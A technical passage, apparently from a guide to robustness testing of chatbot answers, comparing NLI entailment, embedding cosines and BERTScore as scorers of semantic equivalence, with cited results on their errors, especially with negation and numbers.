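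The published accuracy figures also come from answers to the same prompt. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples for each of two question sets and found that the two-way test was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% on CoQA, which asks about a given passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-labelled cases. A perturbation severe enough to garble the output could reduce accuracy in a similar way, making the scorer least reliable on the inputs that damage the generator most.

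### How NLI grouping compares with a person's

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared several grouping methods with a human annotator's judgment. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of them. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

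Two of the methods tested for entailment in both directions, using labels from either GPT-4o-mini or a DeBERTa-based NLI model that was not given the question. The others converted each answer to an embedding and grouped nearby answers. Most of these used DBSCAN, an algorithm that links answers within a set radius of each other, and one used HDBSCAN, a variant that needs no fixed radius.

The comparison used three measures, all of which equal 1 for a perfect match. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the annotator agree on whether the two answers belong together. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs that at least one of them put together. It is the geometric mean of the share of the method's pairs that the annotator also made and the share of the annotator's pairs that the method also made. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping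 predicts the other, and is 0 for unrelated groupings. These are the averages for questions where the annotator found more than one meaning among the 100 answers.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Two-way entailment, NLI model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
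| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The NLI model did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o-mini, and McCabe and colleagues chose it for the rest of their work because it was cheaper. Embeddings did just as well at their best settings, but their results depend on the radius. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27, and a tester without human labels has no easy way to know which radius is right. The NLI model needs no such setting if the tester takes the most probable label.

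McCabe and colleagues also report results for questions where the annotator put all 100 answers in one group. The NLI model had the highest pairwise agreement on these too, at 0.89 against 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are harder to trust because agreement for the embedding method fell from 0.80 to 0.76 as the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.15. A wider radius merges more answers, so it should normally raise agreement when the correct result is a single group.

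An agreement of 0.85 means about one pair in seven got the wrong verdict. Some of those errors come from the grouping, because one misplaced answer is wrongly separated from every member of its proper group. Comparing each answer directly with a baseline avoids those errors. However, most of the answers were a few words long and came from a single model, and one person supplied all the human groupings. A returns policy with conditions and deadlines is probably harder to judge.

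### Answers written by current models

Recent checks on short answers have found error rates similar to those Kuhn and colleagues found. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for groups made by a large DeBERTa model. Claude 4.5 checked the groups first and people then reviewed its verdicts, so the reviewers may have accepted some of its mistakes. Most of the errors involved non-answers, because the NLI model put different ways of saying "I don't know" into separate groups.

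A robustness test would count such a pair as a failure even though the customer learns nothing either time. Farquhar and colleagues handled refusals without the NLI model, by searching GPT-4's answers for phrases such as "not available" and "unclear". Testers can do the same and report refusals separately.

The largest human-labelled test of longer answers among these is by Balamurali and Cheng. They collected 3,000 answers from language models to questions from five datasets, and people judged whether each answer matched a short reference answer. According to the results table, the NLI model, with the question joined to both texts, agreed with people on 83.6% of the answers, the same as GPT-4o. The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, which does not appear in the table. The table's other scores imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a program that accepted every answer would have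 agreed with them about 73% of the time. The test also checked only whether the long answer entailed the short reference, which is the easier direction. It does not show whether an NLI model can tell when one long answer contains something that another lacks.

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) suggests how much the choice between strict and loose rules could matter for such text. An NLI model trained on MNLI compared language models' answers with summaries of people's replies. It labelled 86–90% of the pairs neutral and under 7% contradiction. Few of these pairs could pass a strict test, while more than 93% would pass a rule that forbids only contradiction. The paper interprets the neutral labels as a sign of paraphrasing, but a true paraphrase should be labelled "entailment". The answers may have covered different points from the summaries, or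 the NLI model may tend to label long text neutral. The label counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The opposite error, finding entailment that isn't there, would hide failures. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* describes two forms of it that are likely in chatbot answers. The NLI model often treated a reported statement or an accusation as a fact, and sometimes treated an expected event as one that had happened. If a variant answer changed "your refund has been issued" to "you should expect a refund", a scorer with that weakness might mark the two as equivalent. NLI models also make mistakes with negation and numbers.

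A tester can instead prompt a general language model for the entailment label. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its labels agreed well with those of human raters. A general model isn't always the better choice, however. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a small classifier trained for the purpose matched human judgments of same meaning with 78% accuracy, which was higher than that of GPT-4o or o1-mini.

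### Comparing long answers piece by piece

A single label for two eight-sentence answers does not show which sentences differ, and a tester would want to know if only the eighth gave a different deadline. One remedy is to split both answers into sentences and compare those, which also brings the input closer to the sentence pairs that NLI models are trained on.

Let the baseline consist of sentences *b*₁ to *b*ₘ and the variant of sentences *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. The support for a variant sentence is the highest entailment probability that any baseline sentence gives it:

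support(*v*ⱼ) = max over *i* of P(*b*ᵢ entails *v*ⱼ).

A low value means that the variant contains something the baseline does not. The tester then swaps the roles and repeats the calculation to find baseline sentences that have no counterpart in the variant.

The support values still have to be combined into one verdict, and averaging them can hide the error that matters. If seven sentences have a support of 0.98 and the one with the wrong deadline has 0.02, the average is 0.86. Averaging had this effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026), where an NLI model compared 100 sentences from each of four language models with a reference passage and scored each sentence 1 for contradiction, 3 for neutral or 5 for entailment. Gemini Pro had the highest average, 2.58, but also the highest share of contradicted sentences,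 43%. GPT-4 had the lowest average, 2.24, with 38% contradicted, because none of its sentences counted as entailed.

Taking the lowest support value instead catches the wrong deadline but makes the test fragile. Suppose two equivalent answers have eight sentences each, and the NLI model recognises a supported sentence 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model recognises all 16 sentences as supported in only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of cases, so 56% of equivalent pairs fail. A rule that fails a pair on any contradiction has a similar weakness, because it compares sentences about different things. "Opened items can be returned within 30 days" and "Faulty items can be returned within a year" may both be true, but an inaccurate model could label them contradictory.

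The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the length of the answers. Two answers of eight sentences each give 64 sentence pairs, and testing every pair in both directions takes 128 runs of the NLI model. For 500 pairs of answers, that is 64,000 runs, compared with 1,000 when the model is given whole answers.

Using one whole answer as the premise and a single sentence of the other as the hypothesis reduces the 128 runs to 16. It also helps when one answer uses two sentences to say what the other says in one, because neither of the two would entail the longer sentence by itself. *MinosEval* (2025) supports this arrangement. It splits reference answers into key points and finds that a full response, used as the premise, reliably entails the points it covers. The reverse direction fails because a key point has too little context to entail a whole response. For the same reason, a strict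 test on undivided texts tends to give low scores to equivalent answers of unequal length.

Sentences are not always the right unit to compare. The meaning of "They can be returned within 30 days" depends on what "they" refers to in an earlier sentence, and one long sentence may contain four separate claims. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 break paragraphs into individual factual claims. It divided 21 short biographies, also written by GPT-4, into 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with the division in every case.

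Regenerating a sentence did not work, because the new version often covered another part of the person's life. Instead, the researchers had a language model write six questions for each claim and had the original model answer each question three times. They then used the looser form of the two-way test to compare the new answers with one another and with the claim. This thorough check took a lot of computation, with 2,700 extra answers and up to 10,800 runs of the NLI model for 21 paragraphs. The researchers name the questions as the main source of error, since some missed the obvious point of a claim.

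A robustness test can stop much earlier because the tester already has both texts. The tester extracts the claims from the baseline answer and checks whether the variant entails each one, then does the same with the roles swapped. Only claims on the tester's list of required points have to match.

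## Measuring similarity with embeddings and BERTScore

An embedding scorer processes each answer separately and then compares the two embeddings, whereas an NLI model processes both answers together. The embedding scorer returns a graded score instead of a label, and it is much faster when a tester wants to compare every text with every other. Its drawback is that the network has to summarise each answer without access to the other.

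### From tokens to one vector

Language models such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, produce one embedding per token. A scorer needs one vector for the whole answer, so it combines the token embeddings, a step known as pooling. It usually averages them entry by entry. For example, two tokens with embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 1) would give the vector (2, 2).

Pooling alone measures similarity poorly. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings of how closely the sentences were related, on a scale from 0 to 5. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the cosines put the pairs in the same order as people did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across seven datasets, the mean correlation was 0.55 for averaged BERT embeddings and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives a word the same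 numbers in every sentence.

Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further to make the averages more comparable. Two identical copies of the network encoded the two sentences of an NLI training pair as vectors *u* and *v*. A small classifier received *u*, *v* and their absolute difference |*u* − *v*|, and predicted whether the pair was labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. This training raised the average correlation to 0.75.

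Embeddings can make comparisons among many sentences much faster. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of a BERT model that reads two sentences at a time, or roughly 65 hours on the graphics card that Reimers and Gurevych used. With embeddings, it takes 10,000 runs and about five seconds. A robustness test gains almost nothing from this speedup because it compares each variant answer only with its own baseline. For 500 output pairs, an embedding scorer needs 1,000 runs, the same number as the two-way NLI test.

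### Why the cosine follows the topic

Many sentence encoders learn by contrastive training, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart. In one common form, each training example is a triplet: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* that should end up near it, and a negative *n* that should end up farther away. Reimers and Gurevych minimise

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0),

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least 1. If the distances are 0.8 and 1.2, the loss is 0.6, and training moves the embeddings to reduce it.

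What the network learns depends on which texts count as positives. Reimers and Gurevych trained one version on about 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia. In each triplet, the anchor and the positive came from the same section of an article, and the negative came from a different section. For the anchor "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988", the positive was "Arnold gained media attention in May 2012". These sentences report events 24 years apart. The trained network put the positive closer than the negative in about 80% of the test triplets, which shows that it had learned to recognise a shared theme, but the training did not require it to recognise whether two sentences assert the same thing.

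NLI data includes contradictions, so a network trained on it gets some information about what a sentence asserts. But the classifier that Reimers and Gurevych used could detect a contradiction from a few entries of |*u* − *v*|. Two vectors with several hundred entries can differ in only a few and still have a cosine close to 1. Averaging the token vectors makes this more likely, since an answer and its denial often share most of their tokens.

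Reading the answers separately also makes unfamiliar subjects harder to score. Reimers and Gurevych tested their method on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. When all three subjects appeared in the training data, the embedding method reached a correlation of 0.74, against 0.75 for a BERT model that read both arguments together. When they trained on two subjects and tested on the third, the embedding method fell to 0.51 and the BERT model to 0.57. A shop's returns policy is probably an unfamiliar subject for most encoders.

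Cosine similarity also changes with wording, even when the meaning stays the same. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase the texts of nine English similarity datasets, then tested five encoders on the original and paraphrased versions. Each encoder's average correlation with human ratings was 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter encoder, the best on the original texts, fell from 84.9% to 79.9%. Some of the drop may be due to paraphrases that changed the meaning, since a language model rated them 4.26 out of 5 on average for preserving it. Still, a scorer that is sensitive to wording will raise false alarms in a test where the text generator is free to rephrase.

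### BERTScore matches token by token

BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, rather than averaging a whole answer into one vector. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *BERTScore* to compare a system's output with a reference text, which here is the baseline answer.

Let the tokens of the baseline answer have the embeddings b₁ to bₘ, and those of the variant answer v₁ to vₙ. Then

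R = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(bᵢ, vⱼ),

P = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(bᵢ, vⱼ),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall, R, is the average similarity between each baseline token and its closest match in the variant. It falls when the variant leaves something out. Precision, P, is the average similarity between each variant token and its closest match in the baseline, and it falls when the variant adds something. F1 combines the two and is the version Zhang and colleagues recommend. Swapping the two answers swaps P and R but leaves F1 unchanged, so a tester who keeps only F1 can't tell an omission from an addition.

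Suppose the baseline answer is "Opened items accepted" and the variant is "We accept opened products". The cosines in this table are invented for illustration.

| Baseline token | We | accept | opened | products | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| items | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| accepted | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| **Best match** | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | |

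Recall is the mean of the last column, (0.99 + 0.97 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.98. Precision is the mean of the bottom row, (0.90 + 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.97) / 4 = 0.96. F1 is therefore 0.97. Word order affects the score only through the embeddings, which depend on context.

Now suppose the variant is "We refuse opened products", and that "refuse" has a similarity of 0.93 to "accepted" while the other best matches stay the same. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so a fairly high value is plausible. Recall falls to 0.963, precision to 0.948 and F1 to 0.955. One word reverses the policy, but the score drops by less than 0.02. The effect is even smaller in longer texts, because a drop of 0.05 in one token's best match lowers the average over 100 tokens by only 0.0005. This dilution helps explain why *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 between descriptions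 of a 2% and a 20% revenue increase.

BERTScore can give rare words more weight. For a set of reference sentences, the weight of a token *w* is

idf(w) = −ln(share of the sentences that contain w).

If "can" occurs in 500 of 1,000 baseline answers and "receipt" occurs in five, their weights are 0.69 and 5.30. Weighted recall multiplies each baseline token's best match by that token's weight and divides the sum by the total weight. When Zhang and colleagues compared image-captioning systems, the weights raised the correlation between recall and human judgments from 0.888 to 0.917, but in machine translation the weights helped only sometimes.

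These weights can make a robustness test less sensitive to changes in meaning. "Not" appears in a large share of ordinary answers, so it gets a low weight even where it reverses the meaning. A 30-day deadline also gets a low weight if most of the shop's answers mention it. The weights are unreliable when the set of answers is small, because one or two extra sentences can greatly change a word's estimated frequency.

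### Why scores crowd near the top

The lowest cosine in the illustrative table is 0.84, for "We" and "Opened", although the two words have little in common. Real scores can also be close together. According to PyPI's *BERTScore* page, the software's documentation, good and bad examples get very similar scores when the embeddings come from RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the "learned geometry" of the embeddings.

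A small calculation shows how geometry could have this effect. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared part of length 2, identical for all texts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two texts are unrelated, and so also at right angles to each other, the cosine of the full embeddings is 4/5, or 0.8. If the individual parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6. Identical texts score 1, so all scores fall between 0.6 and 1. The same reasoning applies to a cosine between whole sentences.

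Contrastive training does not necessarily spread the scores out, because a triplet loss only requires a gap between the positive and negative scores. A robustness test narrows the range further because both outputs in a pair answer the same question, so they usually share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even an encoder that gives unrelated texts a cosine near 0 may score most output pairs within a narrow range near the top of the scale.

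### Rescaling changes the numbers, not the order

To make BERTScore easier to read, Zhang and colleagues subtract the score that unrelated text would get. They paired random sentences from a large collection of web pages, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score, β. They call this value a baseline, but it has nothing to do with the baseline answer. The rescaled score is

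(score − β) / (1 − β).

A pair at the random average gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. A pair below the average gets a negative value.

With β = 0.83, the raw score of 0.97 from the table becomes 0.14/0.17, or 0.82, and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.07/0.17, or 0.41. A β of 0.83 is realistic for RoBERTa-large on English text. In the example on PyPI, rescaling turns a raw F1 of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a β of about 0.83.

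Rescaling stretches a difference of 0.07 to 0.41, but it doesn't help the scorer separate good pairs from bad ones. The formula is linear and keeps the pairs in the same order, so a cut-off on the raw score passes the same pairs as the corresponding cut-off on the rescaled score. Confusing the two scales is a serious error, however. A rescaled score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw score of 0.983, so a tester who applied a cut-off of 0.90 to raw scores would accept pairs with a rescaled score as low as 0.41.

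A published BERTScore should be reported with its settings. The software prints a code that records the model, the network layer that supplied the embeddings, the software version, and whether it used rare-word weights or rescaled the result. The choice of model affects the scale of the scores, and Hugging Face, which hosts language models and evaluation tools, warns that BERTScore's agreement with human judgment also depends on the model and the language pair.

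BERTScore can also miss errors in long texts, because RoBERTa and BERT accept at most 510 tokens of text and the software cuts off the rest. If a long answer gives the wrong deadline in its last paragraph, the score may not reflect it.

### Ranking systems and certifying a pair

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore mainly as a way to rank systems. Their main test used the output of 149 machine translation systems, with human reference translations and human judgments of quality. They averaged each system's BERTScore over all its sentences and compared the averages with people's ratings of the systems. They also checked how well the score ordered individual translations.

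| Translation into English from | Correlation for whole systems | Correlation for single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.999 | 0.550 |
| Czech | 0.990 | 0.404 |
| Chinese | 0.988 | 0.264 |

The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so their values are not directly comparable. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Leaving ties aside, the score ranks a pair of translations in the same order as the human judges in (1 + τ)/2 of the comparisons. That is about 78% for German, 70% for Czech and 63% for Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. BERTScore did better than BLEU in all three cases, but it still often ranked two translations in the wrong order.

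Average scores are more reliable than scores for single sentences because random errors partly cancel out. If the score for one sentence has a random error of about 0.05, the average over 3,000 sentences has an error of about 0.001, so a system that is slightly better overall will usually score higher. A robustness test can't benefit from averaging in the same way, because it applies a cut-off to each pair before counting failures. Any error that moves a score across the cut-off either makes an equivalent pair count as a failure or hides a real failure.

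To declare a single pair of texts equivalent, a tester also needs a threshold score that separates "same meaning" from "different meaning", and a metric's correlation with human ratings doesn't provide one. A tester can rank two systems without a threshold, because inflating both averages by 0.1 doesn't change which is higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well BERTScore and older scores separate paraphrases from other sentence pairs. They used PAWS, a set of deliberately difficult pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. On 667 examples, BERTScore's F1 reached an AUROC of 0.685, or 0.693 with extra weight on rare words. BLEU reached 0.527, hardly better than chance. BERTScore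 did better than the older scores but still gave the false paraphrase the higher score in almost a third of comparisons. A BERT classifier trained on both ordinary and swapped pairs reached 0.831.

### Four sets of answers that expose the scorers

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi study semantic entropy and similar measures of uncertainty in language models' answers. Each measure uses a scorer to compare sampled answers in pairs, then a formula to turn the comparisons into one uncertainty value. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on the formula and have taken the scorer ready-made from other tasks.

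To test those scorers, they generated answers to factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and built four sets of pairs. For the first set, they took an answer that contained the correct name or phrase and had the language model replace the key fact while keeping the sentence and style. In one pair, the answers differ only in whether they attribute *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace. The second set pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that ends in the same four words. Here the embedding was Llama's internal state at the last token, which takes little extra computation to obtain because the model has already computed it.

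The other two sets contain pairs that should match. The third pairs the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, for example "Charles Darwin." with a full sentence that also gives the year of publication. The fourth pairs a correct sentence with the bare name from the dataset's answer key. For both sets, the score is an entailment probability from an NLI model. Hoche and colleagues state that they averaged both directions for the third set. The table's last column gives the results of an encoder they trained themselves.

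| Pairs | Same answer? | Ready-made scorer | Mean score | Their trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Contradiction with a shared ending | No | Internal state of Llama | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare name | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Three of the sets contain 1,000 pairs each. The paper's main text gives the same number for the second set, but the appendix reports that only 491 questions produced a suitable pair. The figure of 0.87 is therefore based on about half as many examples.

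The sentence encoder gave the contradictory answers in the first set a mean score of 0.91, but gave the fourth set, where every pair matches, a mean of only 0.36. Familiar sentences with a wrong fact therefore scored far higher on average than correct names standing alone. No single cut-off on that encoder can accept most of the matching pairs in the fourth set and reject most of the altered ones in the first. The 0.91 mean alone would not prove the encoder useless, because a cut-off of 0.95 would still separate contradictory from equivalent answers if the equivalent ones scored 0.98 and varied little.

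"Charles Darwin." does not entail a sentence that also gives the year of publication, so a strict entailment test should fail the pair in that direction. Hoche and colleagues count the pair as equivalent because both answers name the same author, which is a looser relation than mutual entailment. A perfect NLI model would still give about 1 from the long answer to the short one, so the average of the two directions would be at least about 0.5. The mean NLI score of 0.29 implies that the model often missed this entailment. The descriptions of these two sets don't mention attaching the question to the answers, and leaving it out could lower the scores for answers that are only a name.

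The four sets also don't compare the ready-made scorers on equal terms, since each set tests a suspected weakness of one kind of scorer. There is no NLI score for the pairs with a changed key fact, where the NLI model might have done well. The results show that each scorer has a serious weakness, but not which scorer a tester should choose.

### An encoder that learns from right and wrong answers

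Hoche and colleagues' own scorer is a sentence encoder that takes the question together with each answer as input. It averages the token embeddings into one vector and compares two answers by cosine similarity. Because the input includes the question, the score can reflect the part of the answer that matters, such as the author's name for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" or the date for "When did *The Origin of Species* appear?"

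For training, they asked Llama-3.1-8B 3,160 factual questions, ten times each. A second language model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked every answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each of these questions they drew triplets in which the anchor and the positive were right answers and the negative was a wrong answer to the same question. The loss for one triplet was

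max(cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2, 0).

The loss is zero when the similarity to the right answer exceeds the similarity to the wrong one by at least 0.2. If the two similarities are 0.90 and 0.85, the loss is 0.15. All three answers share a topic and often most of their wording, so the network has to use the fact that answers the question to separate them.

Hoche and colleagues then replaced the scorer in existing uncertainty methods and kept the formulas unchanged. They tested six models, three of which answered questions about images, on three datasets each, and sampled 20 answers to every question. For semantic entropy, the mean AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones rose from 0.610 with the NLI model to 0.726 with the trained encoder. The best method with the trained encoder reached 0.759, compared with 0.682 for the best method with a ready-made scorer. Results improved in 120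 of 126 comparisons.

Further experiments changed the training of the encoder in a method that uses cosine similarities directly.

| Version of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.679 |
| Trained on matching answers only | 0.650 |
| With negatives from other questions | 0.705 |
| With wrong answers to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |
| The same, but without seeing the question | 0.742 |

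Giving the encoder the question accounted for 0.017 of the total gain of 0.080, or about a fifth. It helped on all six datasets, with average gains between 0.006 and 0.026. The choice of negatives mattered more. Using wrong answers to the same question, rather than answers to other questions, raised the result from 0.705 to 0.759. An encoder can separate answers to other questions by topic, without learning anything about the disputed fact.

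The trained encoder also gives most weight to the words that matter, without a list of rare words. When a network averages its token embeddings, longer vectors have more influence on the direction of the average. In 232 correct answers to trivia questions, Hoche and colleagues found that the token with the longest vector was inside the correct name or phrase 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random.

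These improvements concern the detection of wrong answers to factual questions, most of which have a short answer such as a name or a date. Hoche and colleagues did not alter the questions, and they do not report how often the encoder is right about a single output pair. A higher AUROC for an uncertainty score based on 20 answers doesn't establish that rate. The closest evidence is the table of four sets, but those pairs come from the same language model as the training data and from a different part of the same question collection. The encoder could score considerably worse on a shop's chat answers.

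Even on those favourable pairs, the encoder's average scores leave little room for a cut-off: 0.45 for answers with a changed fact and 0.57 for correct sentences paired with bare names. Hoche and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for semantic entropy, which lies between the two averages, but individual pairs will fall on both sides. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 improved error detection by a measure closely related to semantic entropy, from 0.724 to 0.751. However, it would also reject the average pair of a correct sentence and a bare name, so it could raise many false alarms in a robustness test.

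The training data also omits a case that robustness testers need. A text generator may answer "Madrid" to the original question about France's capital and "Rome" to the misspelled one. Both answers are wrong, but the test should still detect the change. No triplet pairs one wrong answer with another, so the encoder never learns directly to separate them. Hoche and colleagues report a similarity of 0.98 between two almost identically worded sentences naming Madrid, which suggests that the encoder can group repeated errors, but the example doesn't test two different errors.

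Finally, training on right and wrong answers teaches the encoder to compare answers by what the question asks for. In the returns case, a judge with "Yes" as the answer key could mark both the 30-day and the 90-day answers as right, and training would then move their embeddings closer together. A tester who needs the deadline to match would have to ask about it in the question, for instance by asking how many days the customer has, or check it separately.

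## Changes of meaning the scores miss: negation and numbers

Variant B forbids what the baseline answer allows, and variant C gives a deadline two months too late. Of the errors listed, a shop would most want a robustness test to catch these two. But both variants reuse many of the baseline's words, and embedding-based scorers tend to give higher scores to answers that share wording.

### Why one "not" barely moves a score

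Adding the token "not" to a ten-token answer means that a scorer that averages token embeddings averages eleven vectors instead of ten. If the original ten vectors stay the same, and the new one is as long as their average and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new averages is 10/√101, or about 0.995. For a 20-token answer, it would be about 0.999.

BERTScore, which matches each token with its closest counterpart in the other text, changes just as little when "not" is added. The ten original tokens all match their own copies, so recall stays at 1. If the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.85, precision is 10.85/11, or 0.986, and F1 is 0.993.

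Both calculations leave out how "not" changes the context-dependent embeddings of the words around it. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022), a set of tests for scores of meaning, says this effect might help BERTScore, but still predicts trouble where a small piece of text makes a strong contrast. In Czech, adding two letters to "Jan chodí do práce" (Jan goes to work) gives its opposite, "Jan nechodí do práce". *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) says embedding-based scores will probably rate these two sentences as very similar.

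The negation does leave a trace in the embedding. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had a language model write 1,000 pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", and averaged BERT's token embeddings for each sentence. A simple classifier that used only the entries most closely tied to negation identified the negated sentence with 93% accuracy. However, only 13 of the embedding's 768 entries were strongly linked to negation, and a cosine adds up all 768. The classifier's task was also easier than a scorer's, because it only had to detect negation in a sentence, not determine whether two texts disagree.

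A faithful paraphrase can change the score more than a negation does, because it replaces more words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. An instruction and its natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72, while an instruction and a complete rewording had about 0.06. A robustness test has to handle both kinds of pair, and a scorer that relies on wording will rate the reversal as closer in meaning than the rewording.

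### Tests of negation from 2019 to 2023

BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) used this to test how it handles negation. The test sentences came from a psychology experiment and had the form "A robin is a ___" or "A robin is not a ___". Ettinger compared the probabilities BERT gave to a true and a false ending. The true ending had the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones, so BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" even when the sentence contained "not".

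The results were better for sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". For the negative sentences in this group, the larger of two BERT models always gave the true ending the higher probability. Ettinger suspects that such statements are more common in the training data. The main set had only 72 items built from 18 nouns, and the more natural sentences came from a further 16. Ettinger tested word prediction rather than similarity, but BERTScore and Sentence-BERT both rely on BERT-type embeddings, so they probably share the weakness.

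Leung, Wein and Schneider (2022), in *Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics*, applied both scores to 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs and found high similarities even for the negated pairs. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review this work and larger tests, including one in which Koch and colleagues (2022) damaged sentences step by step. The scores fell when words were dropped or repeated but stayed fairly high when the sentence was negated. In Anschütz and colleagues' own example, BLEURT-20, a later version of the learned score BLEURT, gave 0.67 to a sentence that was both reworded and negated.

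They addressed this with more training. They wrote a program that adds or removes negations by rule, combined its output with existing collections of contradictory sentences, and had a language model paraphrase each original sentence. This gave 68,780 pairs, half negated with a target score of 0 and half equivalent with a target score of 1. They then added human ratings of translations and trained a small BLEURT model, which they called NegBLEURT, and a sentence encoder, NegMPNet.

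They checked both on DEMETR, a collection of translations with planted errors. The figures below show how sensitive each score was to an error. The last row, where the translation is unrelated to the reference, gives an idea of each score's scale.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | Encoder before training | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
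| Another number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Negation lowered the score 19% as much as an unrelated translation did with BLEURT-20, and 57% as much with NegBLEURT. For the encoder, this figure rose from 14% to 63%. Sensitivity to wrong numbers hardly improved. NegBLEURT's score fell three times as much for a misspelled word as for a wrong number, which is a problem for a robustness test in which the text generator may copy the user's typos into its answer. Model size may explain some of the difference between the two BLEURT columns, because NegBLEURT started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20.

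The training also lowered the encoder's average score on a broad collection of embedding tasks, from 58.8 to 57.2. Its score for similarity ratings fell from 80.3 to 77.6, and its score for search fell from 43.1 to 36.1. Anschütz and colleagues regard the encoder as equally good overall before and after the training, but a tester who wants to recognise paraphrases would notice the loss on similarity.

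### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders handle negation better, but they still often get it wrong. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Nine recent encoders gave the paraphrase cosines between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation cosines between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of them scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

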